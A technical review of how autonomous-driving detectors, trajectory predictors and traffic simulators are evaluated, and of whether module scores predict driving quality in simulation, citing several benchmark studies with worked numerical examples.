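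The ranking of the generators also depends on the module being tested. OpenDWM comes last in detection and tracking but third in occupancy, where DriveDreamer-2 overtakes DiST-4D. A generator that suits one module may therefore be a poor choice for testing another.

OpenDWM's results also show how hard it is to find the cause of a low score. For another part of the benchmark, the researchers cropped each requested object's area and used classifiers trained on real images to measure how convincing it looked. The classifiers' average confidence was 36% on OpenDWM's video, the highest of the six generators, compared with 60% on real video. OpenDWM also had the second-best Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which applies the idea of FID to short clips. Yet the detector did worse on OpenDWM's video than on MagicDrive's.

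One possible explanation is that OpenDWM draws convincing objects at slightly wrong distances. A car drawn a little too small still fills most of its cut-out and looks like a car. The detector's position error for matched boxes was 1.04 m on OpenDWM's video, the largest of the six, compared with 0.74 m on real video. Liang and colleagues suggest instead that training OpenDWM on several datasets may have made its video less like nuScenes, the only dataset used to train the detector. If they are right, the score penalises OpenDWM for variety that could be useful in a test.

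Human ratings of realism cannot replace these measurements. People rated the overall realism of DiST-4D's video at 2.3 on average, on a scale where real video scores 10, but the detector kept 61% of the mAP and 87% of the map mIoU that it achieves on real video. Modules can evidently tolerate many faults that people notice immediately.

### Why generated scenes can be too easy

Generated video can also make a detector look better than it is.

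A generator and a detector that are both trained on nuScenes learn from the same cities, cameras and common types of vehicle. A high score on the generator's video is therefore weak evidence that the detector will perform well in a city that was in neither network's training data.

Some generators also receive real images from the scene they must generate. DriveDreamer-2 and DiST-4D, the two best generators for detection in *WorldLens*, start from recorded frames. This can greatly improve image quality. When Zhu and colleagues gave WorldSplat a real first frame, its FVD improved from 74.1 to 16.6. A generator can copy the colour and shape of a parked car from such a frame, but testers often want scenes that never happened, for which no real frame exists.

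A layout also leaves out most of what makes an object hard to see. A box labelled "pedestrian" doesn't specify a dark coat, an umbrella or a bent posture, so a generator can fill it with a typical, clearly visible person. Suppose a detector finds 95% of typical pedestrians and 40% of unusual ones, and a fifth of real pedestrians are unusual. Its recall on real streets is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84. If the generator draws every pedestrian as a typical one, recall rises to 0.95 even if every box is correct, because the test no longer includes the unusual pedestrians that the detector misses most often.

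Generators also learn which things usually appear together. *DrivePTS* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that MagicDrive failed to change the road when the map was edited. Its authors suggest that generators associate a row of parked cars with a straight road, for example, and so don't add a side road next to the cars. Their own generator learns roads and objects separately to weaken such associations, and their example images show it adding new side roads and junctions. But the detector scores in their paper come from the original nuScenes layouts, where the usual combinations are correct. A good score on those layouts doesn't show that a generator can produce the unusual scenes that a tester would need it for.

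Choosing a generator by its detector score adds another bias. Suppose a detector relies on the dark shadow under a car. A generator that draws a strong shadow under every car will score well with this detector, so the tester will tend to choose it. If the tester then uses the generated video to test the same detector, the test will hide the detector's dependence on shadows. Selecting the generator with a different detector helps only if the two detectors rely on different cues.

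### Comparing generated video with the real recording

Some of these problems are easier to detect if a real recording of the same scene exists. In *ZYT-World* (2026), the ZYT AI Team ran a fixed version of the detector YOLO on generated video and on the matching real video. The test covered 249 scenes from the company's own recordings, with seven cameras and 72 frames per scene. The detector's output on the real images served as the reference, as in the paired tests on reconstructed scenes. The project's layouts would have been a poor ground truth because they come from the car's own perception software, whose output contains misses and false positives.

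The researchers report several measures of agreement, including the overlap of paired boxes and the difference in the number of objects. Their main one is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They used it to compare a slow generator with three faster ones trained to imitate it. The slow generator refines a whole clip in 40 steps. The fast ones produce the video moment by moment, using one, two or four steps for each moment. A simulation that responds to the car requires video produced this way. Lower values are better for FID, FVD and LPIPS.

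| Generator | FID | FVD | LPIPS | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 40 steps | 11.6 | 116.6 | 0.241 | 0.712 |
| Fast, 4 steps | 10.5 | 118.2 | 0.268 | 0.567 |
| Fast, 2 steps | 10.0 | 102.5 | 0.265 | 0.574 |
| Fast, 1 step | 11.8 | 123.3 | 0.266 | 0.581 |

The two-step generator beats the slow one on FID and FVD, but its F1 is 19% lower. A tester who chose between them by FID and FVD would pick the video on which the detector's output is less like its output on real images. The two-step generator's LPIPS is worse, which is consistent with the tests on reconstructed scenes, where LPIPS matched VAD's mAP more closely.

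The number of steps doesn't explain the drop in F1, because the one-step generator has a slightly higher F1 than the four-step one. The change from generating whole clips at once to generating them moment by moment is a more likely cause, although the training method changed at the same time.

Even the last stage of a generator affects the detector's score. The slow generator first produces a compressed video, which a separate network, the decoder, turns into images. With the same detector, requested scenes and compressed video, F1 was 0.712, 0.705 or 0.687 depending on the decoder.

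F1 is a limited measure of realism, partly because it can miss changes in motion. Between successive versions of the slow generator, it varied by only 1.1%, while a measure of how naturally things moved varied by 16.3%. Like detection agreement, F1 can also be high for a poor detector. The paper calls its measures "diagnostic proxies" for whether a simulator is suitable and does not treat them as a replacement for testing the driving system.

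### Whether the camera moves as requested

A layout specifies the camera's path as well as the objects. Suppose the tester asks for the car carrying the camera to drive 30 m straight ahead, towards a parked van that should then be 10 m away. If the generated video shows the car moving only 25 m, the van appears 15 m away. A detector that correctly places the van at 15 m is then 5 m off the label, which exceeds all four nuScenes distance limits.

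Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, examine how well generators follow such requests. They focus mainly on generators that act as simulators for a complete driving system. They argue that such a generator, unlike a conventional simulator, is an untested learned model, so developers must validate it before using its results as evidence. They propose a ladder of five levels, each of which requires the ones below it.

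| Level | What the developers must show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks plausible |
| L1 | Different driving commands lead to correspondingly different video |
| L2 | The reactions are valid within stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and the simulator detects and refuses requests outside those conditions |
| L3 | A tester can tell whether a failure came from the simulator or from the driving system |
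| L4 | Within the stated conditions, results in simulation correlate with results in reality |

L0 alone does not make a result admissible as evidence. L3 addresses the problem illustrated by the missed pedestrian, but the researchers note that it requires data on real failures, which are scarce.

They tested two generators, Vista and Epona, on L0, L1 and part of L2. They gave each generator driving commands for 400 nuScenes clips, divided equally among eight manoeuvres such as turning or stopping. A separate network then estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from the generated video.

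| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| FVD with features more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Videos showing the requested manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the requested path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Videos ending within 3 m of the requested endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest time with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

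Vista had the better visual quality, but Epona followed commands better on every measure. Both generators responded to the commands, since they produced the requested manoeuvre more often than the one video in eight expected by chance. But Vista's average path error is large enough to make the labels of many stationary objects useless.

The result comes from only two generators, which differ in design, size and training data, so it shows that visual quality and how closely a video follows commands can diverge, but not how often they do. The researchers scored previously published Vista videos but generated the Epona videos themselves, using a converted form of the commands.

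The same question applies to the measuring network as to a detector. Its path estimates were off by an average of 0.77 m on real clips, but its errors may be larger on generated ones, so some of the 4.56 m could be its own error. The difference between Vista and Epona would be misleading only if the network were much less accurate on Vista's images than on Epona's.

### Where the protocol is useful

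Researchers who develop generators can reasonably answer that they never meant the protocol to test detectors. Wang and colleagues use detector scores to measure how well the images match their labels, and the scores suit that purpose. BEVFormer receives only the images as input. If it detects most of the requested objects in the right places and few others, the generator must have drawn most of them correctly. A high score is therefore good evidence that the images match their labels, but a low score does not identify the cause.

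The protocol also works for comparing two versions of a generator, because the detector's own faults affect both. The comparison is most informative when researchers use the same layouts and image size for both versions and include the detector's score on real images reduced to that size. Correct labels still don't guarantee that the video is useful for other purposes, such as training. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the benefit of adding video from earlier generators became negligible once the detector trained only on real data was trained for equally long.

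Using a detector to remove badly drawn objects from a test set can also remove objects that are present but hard to see. Suppose a tester requests 1,000 pedestrians and a checking detector finds 700. Of the other 300, the generator left out 100 and drew 200 who are hard to see. Discarding all 300 removes the wrong labels, but also the 200 pedestrians that another detector would be most likely to miss. To remove only the wrong labels, someone has to look at the 300 images.

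## What goes wrong when a trajectory predictor is tested on simulated traffic?

When a trajectory predictor is tested on simulated traffic, the displacement error measures how well it anticipates the traffic model that controls the simulated road users. The error is informative about real roads only if those road users move as real ones do. The labels do match the simulation, because the ground truth for a forecast is where the simulated road user goes next, whereas generated video can fail to show what its labels describe.

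### A driver who follows a formula

Simulators often move cars with a car-following rule. A common one, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), computes a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the car ahead and the speed Δv at which that gap is closing:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], with s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the driver's preferred speed, s₀ the gap when stationary, T the time gap the driver keeps, a the maximum acceleration and b a comfortable rate of braking. Suppose v₀ = 14 m/s, s₀ = 2.5 m, T = 1 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 2.5 m/s². With these values, a car travelling at 10 m/s, 20 m behind one travelling at 5 m/s, always brakes at 1.3 m/s². A predictor that has learned the formula can forecast this braking almost perfectly.

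Human drivers behave less regularly than rule-based simulated ones. Suppose the ego car (the car that carries the system under test) pulls in ahead of another car. The rule-based driver always brakes, but only 70% of human drivers do. Predictors A and B both forecast one path with braking and one without, and both paths are exact, so minFDE is zero for both predictors. A gives the braking path a probability of 70%, and B gives it 100%. The table shows the average penalty (1 − p)² that Argoverse 2 adds to minFDE, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the path the car took.

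| Other driver | Penalty for A | Penalty for B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, always brakes | 0.09 | 0 |
| Human, brakes 70% of the time | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The simulated test ranks B first, although A is right about people and scores better on them.

Random variation helps only if it resembles the variation among real drivers. Liang (2025), in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, rebuilt Waymo recordings in SUMO, a rule-based traffic simulator, and drew each car's reaction time, minimum gap and other settings at random. In one scene, a car approaching a yellow light stopped in one run and drove on in two others. But Liang chose most of the distributions, and also had to choose the routes, because the recordings don't include them. The rule for choosing routes favours main roads over side roads. If it produced fewer turns than real drivers make, a predictor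 tested on these cars would be penalised for predicting turns at the real rate.

### Cleaner inputs than a car receives

Simulated positions are exact and the tracks have no gaps, unless the tester adds faults like those in the robustness tests reviewed by Hagenus and colleagues. A predictor can therefore look more accurate than it would with a real detector, whose position errors of 0.3 m can shift a six-second forecast by several metres.

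The map can also be too complete. Liang found that Waymo's records of traffic lights are almost always incomplete, because the recording car's sensors capture only the lights for its own approach. Some records are also wrong. In one scene, the record showed a red light for a left turn while cars were making the turn. SUMO needs the state of every light, so Liang estimated the missing ones from the traffic. A predictor given this completed map would know more about the junction than a car driving through it usually could.

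Some simulations also leave out road users who come into view late. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert et al., 2023) describes a contest for traffic models in which no road user may appear after the simulation starts. Such a test would never include a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, though the paper notes that a planner must be careful around these hidden areas.

### When the recorded future no longer applies

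A tester can start from a recording and change only part of it, rather than inventing all the traffic. But the recorded futures are then no longer valid for any road user who would have reacted to the change.

Suppose the tester makes the ego car stop 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s. The following car covers 40 m in the next four seconds of the recording, so in the altered scene it drives through the ego car. A sensible forecast has it stopping after 18 m. That forecast has a final error of 22 m against the recording, while a forecast that ignores the ego car has an error of zero.

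Li and colleagues measured how often replayed traffic causes such collisions in AETHER, their simulator of reconstructed scenes. They tested four planners rather than predictors, but the cause is the same. They ran the same 656 episodes with replayed traffic and with reactive traffic. Each reactive vehicle follows its recorded path and speed until something blocks it, then brakes according to the IDM. A collision counts as the ego car's fault unless the ego car is stationary or a faster vehicle hits it from behind.

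| Episodes with a collision | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Not the ego car's fault | 195 | 9 |
| The ego car's fault | 113 | 139 |

With replay, 39 to 47% of episodes ended in a collision, depending on the planner. Of the collisions that were not the ego car's fault, 98% were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the ego car. Usually the ego car had merely fallen behind its recorded position, and the vehicle behind it kept going.

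Li and colleagues conclude that replay inflates collision rates and under-counts the collisions that the ego car causes. The first claim is well supported, but the second is uncertain because the rise from 113 to 139 such collisions is four percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 10. The second claim is still plausible, since a rear-end collision may end an episode before the ego car makes a mistake.

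The near-disappearance of rear-end collisions is also less informative than it looks, because the rule makes following cars brake for the ego car. The researchers say they have not tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving. When they replaced that traffic with a few IDM cars, the collision outcome changed in about half of the episodes, compared with 5 to 6% when they repeated runs unchanged. The replacement changed the traffic's density as well as its behaviour.

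### Bending the road

Without a valid future to compare forecasts with, a tester must define error another way, which is difficult. *Stay on Track* (2023) points out that if a tester makes a car swerve within its lane, a forecast that the car will enter the opposite lane could be reasonable. A tester can avoid this problem by looking for forecasts that are wrong whatever the driver intended.

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, did this by bending the road. They took scenes from the first Argoverse dataset and shifted every point of the road more than 5 m ahead of the car sideways, which produced a single bend, a double bend or a series of ripples. To keep each scene drivable, they limited the car's past speed to

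v_max = √(μgR)

where μ is the friction coefficient (0.7), g is gravity and R is the radius of the tightest bend. For a radius of 20 m, the limit is 11.7 m/s.

Nobody had driven on the altered roads, so instead of measuring displacement error, the researchers counted the scenes in which at least one point of the forecast lay off the road.

| Predictor | Original scenes | Altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
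| DATF | 2% | 82% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
| Rule that follows the lane centre | 0% | 0% |

The rule's success suggests that a car could have stayed on these roads. The researchers think the learned predictors failed because, in most recordings, a car's past movement shows where it is going, so the predictors had little need for the map.

These are worst-case figures because, for each scene and predictor, the researchers searched up to 60 alterations for the one that put the largest share of the forecast's points off the road. Only 44% of the scenes that made DATF fail also made LaneGCN fail. The car's past movement was also artificial, because it was the original track, slowed where necessary, rather than the track of a driver who had seen a bend coming.

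To check whether the failures also occur on real roads, Bahari and colleagues searched public maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for streets resembling the altered ones. LaneGCN's predicted paths left the road on these streets too. This only partly confirms the failures, because the researchers show individual examples without a failure rate and the maps do not record how anyone drove there.

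The test did detect an improvement that displacement error did not show. After further training on altered scenes, LaneGCN's off-road rate fell from 66% to 46%, but its average and final displacement errors on the original scenes stayed at 1.35 and 2.98 m. On the same test, *Stay on Track* later cut off-road forecasts by more than 90% with a wrapper that makes predictors work in road-following coordinates.

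### Removing bystanders

Some changes to a recorded scene should leave the recorded future valid. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) removed road users who had no influence on the recording car, so its actual path could still serve as ground truth. Five people watched each Waymo scene and marked every road user who might affect the car's driving. The researchers kept any road user marked by at least one person, about 13% of the total on average, and deleted the rest. They then compared the predictors' minADE, in metres, for the recording car before and after the deletion.

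| Predictor | Original minADE | minADE after removal | Average change per scene, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 (38%) |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 (27%) |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 (26%) |

The mean error rose by only 3 to 6%, because gains in some scenes offset losses in others. MultiPath++, for example, improved in 43% of scenes. In a few scenes, the error changed by several metres. Once the bystanders were removed, some forecasts broke the rules of the road. The researchers took this as a sign that the predictors had been using other road users to infer where the road was.

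Roelofs and colleagues paired a real recorded path with a street from which cars had been deleted, and did not check whether the same failures occur on streets that really were empty. Using their labels to decide which cars to delete may also have removed useful information. If the recording car was behind a queue of five cars, labellers were told to mark only the one directly in front, and the other four were deleted. The brake lights of the car at the head of the queue might have been the earliest sign that everyone was about to slow down, so a predictor that reacts to the loss of those four cars is not necessarily at fault.

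The researchers also compared each predictor's forecasts from before and after the deletion, which doesn't require knowing the true future. They drew each set of six forecast paths on a grid of half-metre cells and computed the IoU of the two sets. A tester could do the same in simulated traffic, but a low IoU shows only that the forecasts changed, not which set was better.

### How Waymo scores realism

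If simulated road users behaved exactly as real ones do in the same situations, a predictor would have the same average error on them as on the road. Waymo's Sim Agents challenge tries to measure how closely traffic models match real behavior. Waymo held no formal contests in 2026, but its leaderboards remain open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*.

A traffic model receives one second of a recording and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Waymo's *Sim Agents* lists ten features for comparing these with the recording. Four describe motion, including speed and acceleration. Three concern other road users: collisions, distance to the nearest one and time to collision. The last three cover distance to the road edge, leaving the road and running a red light.

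For each feature, the evaluator makes a histogram of the values in the 32 simulations and uses it to estimate the probability of the recorded value. Suppose 40% of a car's simulated speeds fall in the same bin as its recorded speed at one moment, and 10% do at another. The speed score for these two moments is the geometric mean of the probabilities, √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2. The realism score is a weighted mean of the scores for all the features.

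A perfect score of 1 cannot be reached. Montali and colleagues submitted 32 copies of the recording, which scored 0.722 under the 2023 rules. A car's speed changes over eight seconds, so even in the copies its speeds fall into several bins. Scores from later versions are not directly comparable. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports that a model that keeps every road user's velocity constant scores 0.40 on the 2025 leaderboard.

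### Why a high realism score is not enough

Liang compared SUMO with learned traffic models under the 2024 rules, and then let three of the simulators run for 60 seconds.

| Traffic model | Realism | minADE (m) | Collision rate, 60 s | Off-road rate, 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.751 | 1.54 | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| TrafficBots v1.5 | 0.699 | 1.88 | 25.1% | 15.3% |
| SUMO | 0.653 | 5.83 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

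SUMO's realism score is 87% of SMART's, but even the closest of its 32 simulated futures is on average almost 6 m from the recorded one. Its cars keep plausible speeds and distances but often go somewhere other than where the recorded cars went. TrafficBots has a higher realism score than SUMO, but its traffic breaks down over the course of a minute. A predictor tested late in such a run would have to forecast collisions that real drivers rarely have.

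Errors in the recordings also distort the score. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse checked 5,000 Waymo scenes and found that 4.2% of the recorded tracks contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Almost all of the collisions must be labelling errors, since the dataset shows ordinary driving. Collisions and leaving the road make up half of the realism score. When Cornelisse set every collision and off-road flag to zero for the recorded paths, they scored only 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a Waymo scene in which noise makes the recorded car appear to hit the edge of the road, so safer simulated drivers score worse. Similarly, in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), SMART has a higher realism score (0.755) than agents that collide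 less often (0.725).

A traffic model can also have the same errors as the predictor it is used to test. Every entry in the 2023 contest built on an existing trajectory predictor, and most built on one called MTR. If MTR underestimates how often drivers turn left, a traffic model derived from it may produce too few left turns, and MTR's forecasts will then look accurate on that simulated traffic.

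Another gap in the challenge is that entrants simulate the ego car along with everyone else, so a traffic model never has to react to a car it does not control. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) takes 2,636 scenes from the nuPlan dataset and replaces the ego car's recorded future with a different one, such as another turn, a lane change or an earlier stop. The changes were chosen to create conflicts that the other drivers could avoid by reacting. When the other road users just repeated their recorded movements, the ego car collided with one of them in 83% of the scenes.

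Since these scenes have no true future, the researchers counted collisions with the ego car in which the other vehicle was at fault. They also ran the models in the usual way, letting them control the ego car, and measured ADE against the recording. One of the models driving the other vehicles was MTR itself.

| Model | ADE (m), model controls ego car | Collisions per scene, model controls ego car | Collisions per scene, ego car changed |
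|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2.55 | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| CTG | 1.94 | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| VBD | 1.16 | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| SMART | 0.80 | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK | 0.80 | 0.010 | 0.143 |

SMART's collisions rose elevenfold when it no longer controlled the ego car. MTR's displacement error was three times SMART's, but the two models had almost the same number of collisions in the changed scenes. CTG had a lower displacement error than MTR but four times as many collisions. A low displacement error on recorded traffic is therefore weak evidence that a model will respond sensibly when the ego car does something new.

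Avoiding collisions does not make the responses realistic either. A model that brakes hard whenever the ego car comes near would score well on collision avoidance, though many human drivers would hold their speed. Zhang and colleagues could not compare the responses with real ones, because the ego car never made those manoeuvres on the road.

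## Does a better module score mean better driving?

Several groups have tested whether a module with a better score, such as a trajectory predictor with a lower minADE, makes the car drive better. They put different modules into the same driving system and compared each module's score with how the car then drove. They all used simulated driving, so none of their results shows how scores relate to driving on real roads.

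Most of them report a correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1. A coefficient of 1 between mAP and driving quality would mean that driving quality rises in a straight line with mAP, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Prediction error should fall as driving improves, so its coefficient should be close to −1.

### Eight predictors and two planners

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the foundational experiment on prediction, reported in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* They first recorded about 60,000 scenes in SUMMIT, a simulator of crowded streets built on CARLA, and used them to train the predictors and measure ADE and minADE in the usual way. They then drove a simulated car through 50 scenarios with each of eight predictors, which ranged from a constant-velocity rule to neural networks such as LaneGCN.

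The car followed a fixed path, and one of two planners chose its speed. The simpler planner, RVO, assumes a single future for each road user and avoids collisions on that basis. The other, DESPOT, accounts for uncertainty and how other road users react to the car. Driving performance was the average of three rescaled measures: how often the car came within 1 m of another road user, its average speed, and the jerkiness of its motion.

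| Error measure | Correlation with driving, RVO | Correlation with driving, DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| ADE on recorded scenes | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| minADE on recorded scenes | −0.70 | +0.20 |
| ADE measured while driving | −0.77 | −0.51 |

(The paper gives the shift in the coefficient that each change of measure produces. The values above follow from those shifts.)

ADE on recorded scenes did not indicate how well the car drove with RVO, and with DESPOT the car tended to drive better with the less accurate predictors. However, with only eight predictors, a correlation coefficient must be beyond about ±0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the −0.77 is.

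### The dynamics gap

Tran and colleagues attribute most of the problem to what they call the dynamics gap. A predictor influences what the car does, and the car influences the road users whose movements the predictor forecasts.

Suppose an autonomous car approaches a driver waiting to pull out of a side street. With predictor A, which expects the driver to wait, the car keeps its speed and the driver waits. With predictor B, which expects the driver to pull out, the car slows down and the driver takes the gap. Each forecast comes true when the car acts on it, but B's would count as an error if it were scored on a recording in which the driver waited.

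The recorded scenes came from the same simulator as the drives, so differences between real and simulated traffic cannot explain why ADE worked better when measured during the drives. But the dynamics gap is only part of the explanation. With RVO, replacing ADE with minADE on the recorded scenes improved the correlation almost as much as measuring ADE during the drives. The evidence for the dynamics gap therefore comes largely from DESPOT, where minADE helped much less.

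The error measured while driving also has an advantage over the others because it comes from the same drives as the performance score. A chaotic street can both increase prediction errors and make the car drive badly, whichever predictor it uses. A tester who has already run the drives can look directly at how the car drove.

Neither kind of error includes computing time. In the main experiment the simulator waited for slow predictors, which real traffic does not do. The next table shows driving performance with DESPOT when the simulator ran in real time and when it ran about 10 or 30 times slower.

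| Predictor | Time per prediction | Real time | 10 times slower | 30 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

The constant-velocity rule beat every learned predictor when they had to run in real time, but LSTM, a small neural network, overtook it when the predictors had more time to compute. A tester who compared predictors by ADE alone would miss this change in ranking.

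### A prediction score that changes with the scene

Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, argue that a planner needs different things from a predictor in different places. On a quiet motorway it mainly needs accuracy. At a busy junction it needs to know every direction in which the other cars might go. Their score, ED-Eva, combines the two:

score = P × diversity − (1 − P) × ADE

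P is the probability that the scene is critical, which a neural network estimates from the recent movements of the car and its nearest neighbours. Diversity measures how widely the predicted positions spread. If the positions have a standard deviation of 2 m along the road and 0.5 m across it, diversity is 2 × 0.5 = 1. With an ADE of 2 m, a scene with P = 0.9 scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, and a scene with P = 0.1 scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.7.

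The researchers ran one planner with each of three learned predictors on 9,059 nuScenes scenarios, and correlated the predictors' scores with an overall measure of safety, comfort and efficiency. They reversed the sign of ADE, so a useful score should have a positive coefficient in every column.

| Score | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE, sign reversed | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
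| Diversity alone | −0.59 | +0.61 | −0.59 |
| ED-Eva | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.18 |

The car drove better in scenes with higher ADE, the opposite of what would be expected from an error metric. Speed is a likely reason. Fast traffic is harder to forecast to the metre, but it tends to occur on open roads, where the car can also make smooth progress. In the paper's breakdown, larger errors went with greater efficiency and less jerk, which fits this explanation.

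ED-Eva's correlation with driving performance has the right sign for all three predictors, but at 0.18 to 0.27 it explains only 3 to 7% of the variation. Some of that correlation could reflect which kinds of scene are easy to drive in rather than the quality of the forecasts, because the same forecasts in the example above score 0.7 or −1.7 depending on P.

Da and colleagues also calculated each coefficient across scenes for one predictor at a time. They intend the score to be used for choosing between predictors, but these coefficients do not show whether the predictor with the best score would also drive best.

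### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

Because AP gives every object of a class the same weight, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed to let a planner decide which errors matter. Their measure, planning KL-divergence (PKL), works as follows:

1. A neural planner learns from recorded drives to predict where a car will go. Given a map and the objects of the past two seconds, it assigns a probability to every 30 cm cell of the surroundings, at 16 moments over the next four seconds.
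2. The tester runs the planner on the true objects, which gives the probabilities P, and on the detected objects, which gives Q.
3. For each moment, the tester computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P × ln(P/Q), over all cells, and adds up the results.

Suppose the car can end up in only two cells, one if it brakes for a pedestrian and one if it drives on. With the true objects, the planner gives braking a probability of 90%. If the detections are perfect, that probability stays the same and the divergence is zero. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the probability falls to 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) = 1.76. If the detector instead misses a parked car far behind and the probability falls only to 88%, the divergence is 0.002.

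When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene, NDS hardly depended on which five they deleted, while PKL penalised the loss of close and fast vehicles more. They also generated scenes on which PKL and the standard metrics gave conflicting results, and people's judgements matched PKL 79% of the time.

However, human agreement is not evidence about driving, and PKL measures how much a plan changes but not whether it gets worse. A phantom object that makes the car brake needlessly could produce the same PKL as a missed pedestrian. The result also depends on the planner, since another planner might react to different objects. The paper's planner put its highest probability on the correct cell only 19% of the time.

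### Simple detection scores can predict driving well

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, compared detection metrics with driving outcomes. They trained lidar detectors of eight designs and saved each after 36 and 72 hours of training, which gave them 16 detectors. They then used each detector to drive 36 routes of about 1.5 km through dense CARLA traffic, with the same tracker and the same planner, PlanT.

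The table gives the absolute value of each correlation. CARLA's driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

| Metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| AP | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average difference between plans | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| AP weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
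| Final difference between plans | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The two "difference between plans" metrics measure the distance in metres between the path planned from true objects and the path planned from detected ones. They did no better than plain AP on the driving score and clearly worse on collisions. This is surprising for metrics designed around the planner, but the researchers did not test PKL, so the result does not settle its value.

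Giving nearby objects more weight in AP raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Part of the advantage of NDS seems to come from matching boxes by centre distance. Even without its terms for errors in position, size, heading and velocity, NDS had a correlation of 0.82 with the driving score.

NDS's lead over AP is too small to rely on. For 16 independent detectors, a 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.852 would run from about 0.62 to 0.95, and these 16 are not independent because they form eight pairs. Including half-trained detectors may also have raised all the correlations, because detectors that differ a lot are easier to rank.

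Schreier and colleagues also calculated the detection scores from logs of each detector's own drives. As with prediction error measured while driving, the correlation with driving performance might be weaker if the scores came from a fixed set of recordings. The researchers point out that calculating the metrics takes four minutes while the drives take three days per detector, but in this study the metrics were calculated from the logs of those drives, so the drives were still needed.

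### The same boxes help one planner more than another

Schreier and colleagues tested all 16 detectors with the same planner, which they name as a limitation. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) show why this limitation matters. They took three published camera-based detectors that performed poorly on a new vehicle and adapted them to its cameras without retraining. They then compared the original and adapted versions in simulated 16-second drives with two planners.

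| Boxes given to the planner | Vehicle mAP | Success with PDM-Closed | Success with Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1, original | 0.029 | 71.4% | 48.0% |
| Detector 1, adapted | 0.450 | 79.9% | 60.7% |
| Detector 2, original | 0.346 | 79.9% | 56.1% |
| Detector 2, adapted | 0.446 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| Detector 3, original | 0.204 | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| Detector 3, adapted | 0.405 | 82.4% | 58.9% |
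| True objects | – | 89.7% | 56.8% |

Doubling detector 3's mAP raised the success rate by six points with PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, and slightly lowered it with Diffusion Planner, a learned one. Diffusion Planner did worse with the true objects than with four of the six sets of detections. Its own planning errors apparently limit it so much that better detections make little difference, or it may have adjusted to imperfect inputs in ways the paper does not examine.

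Across the six sets of detections, the correlation between mAP and success is 0.95 with PDM-Closed and 0.80 with Diffusion Planner. The second correlation is mostly due to one detector that found almost nothing. Without that detector, the correlations fall to 0.81 and 0.09. A large difference in mAP therefore probably affects driving with any planner, but for detectors of similar quality, the benefit of a higher mAP depends on the planner.

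### A worse map and nearly the same plan

For segmentation, the closest evidence comes from *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025). Pseudo-simulation tests a planner in two stages. In the first, the planner receives a real recording and plans the next four seconds. In the second, it plans again from several positions where the car might be by then, using images that the researchers rendered in advance by Gaussian splatting. Second-stage results count for more when they start closer to where the first plan ended.

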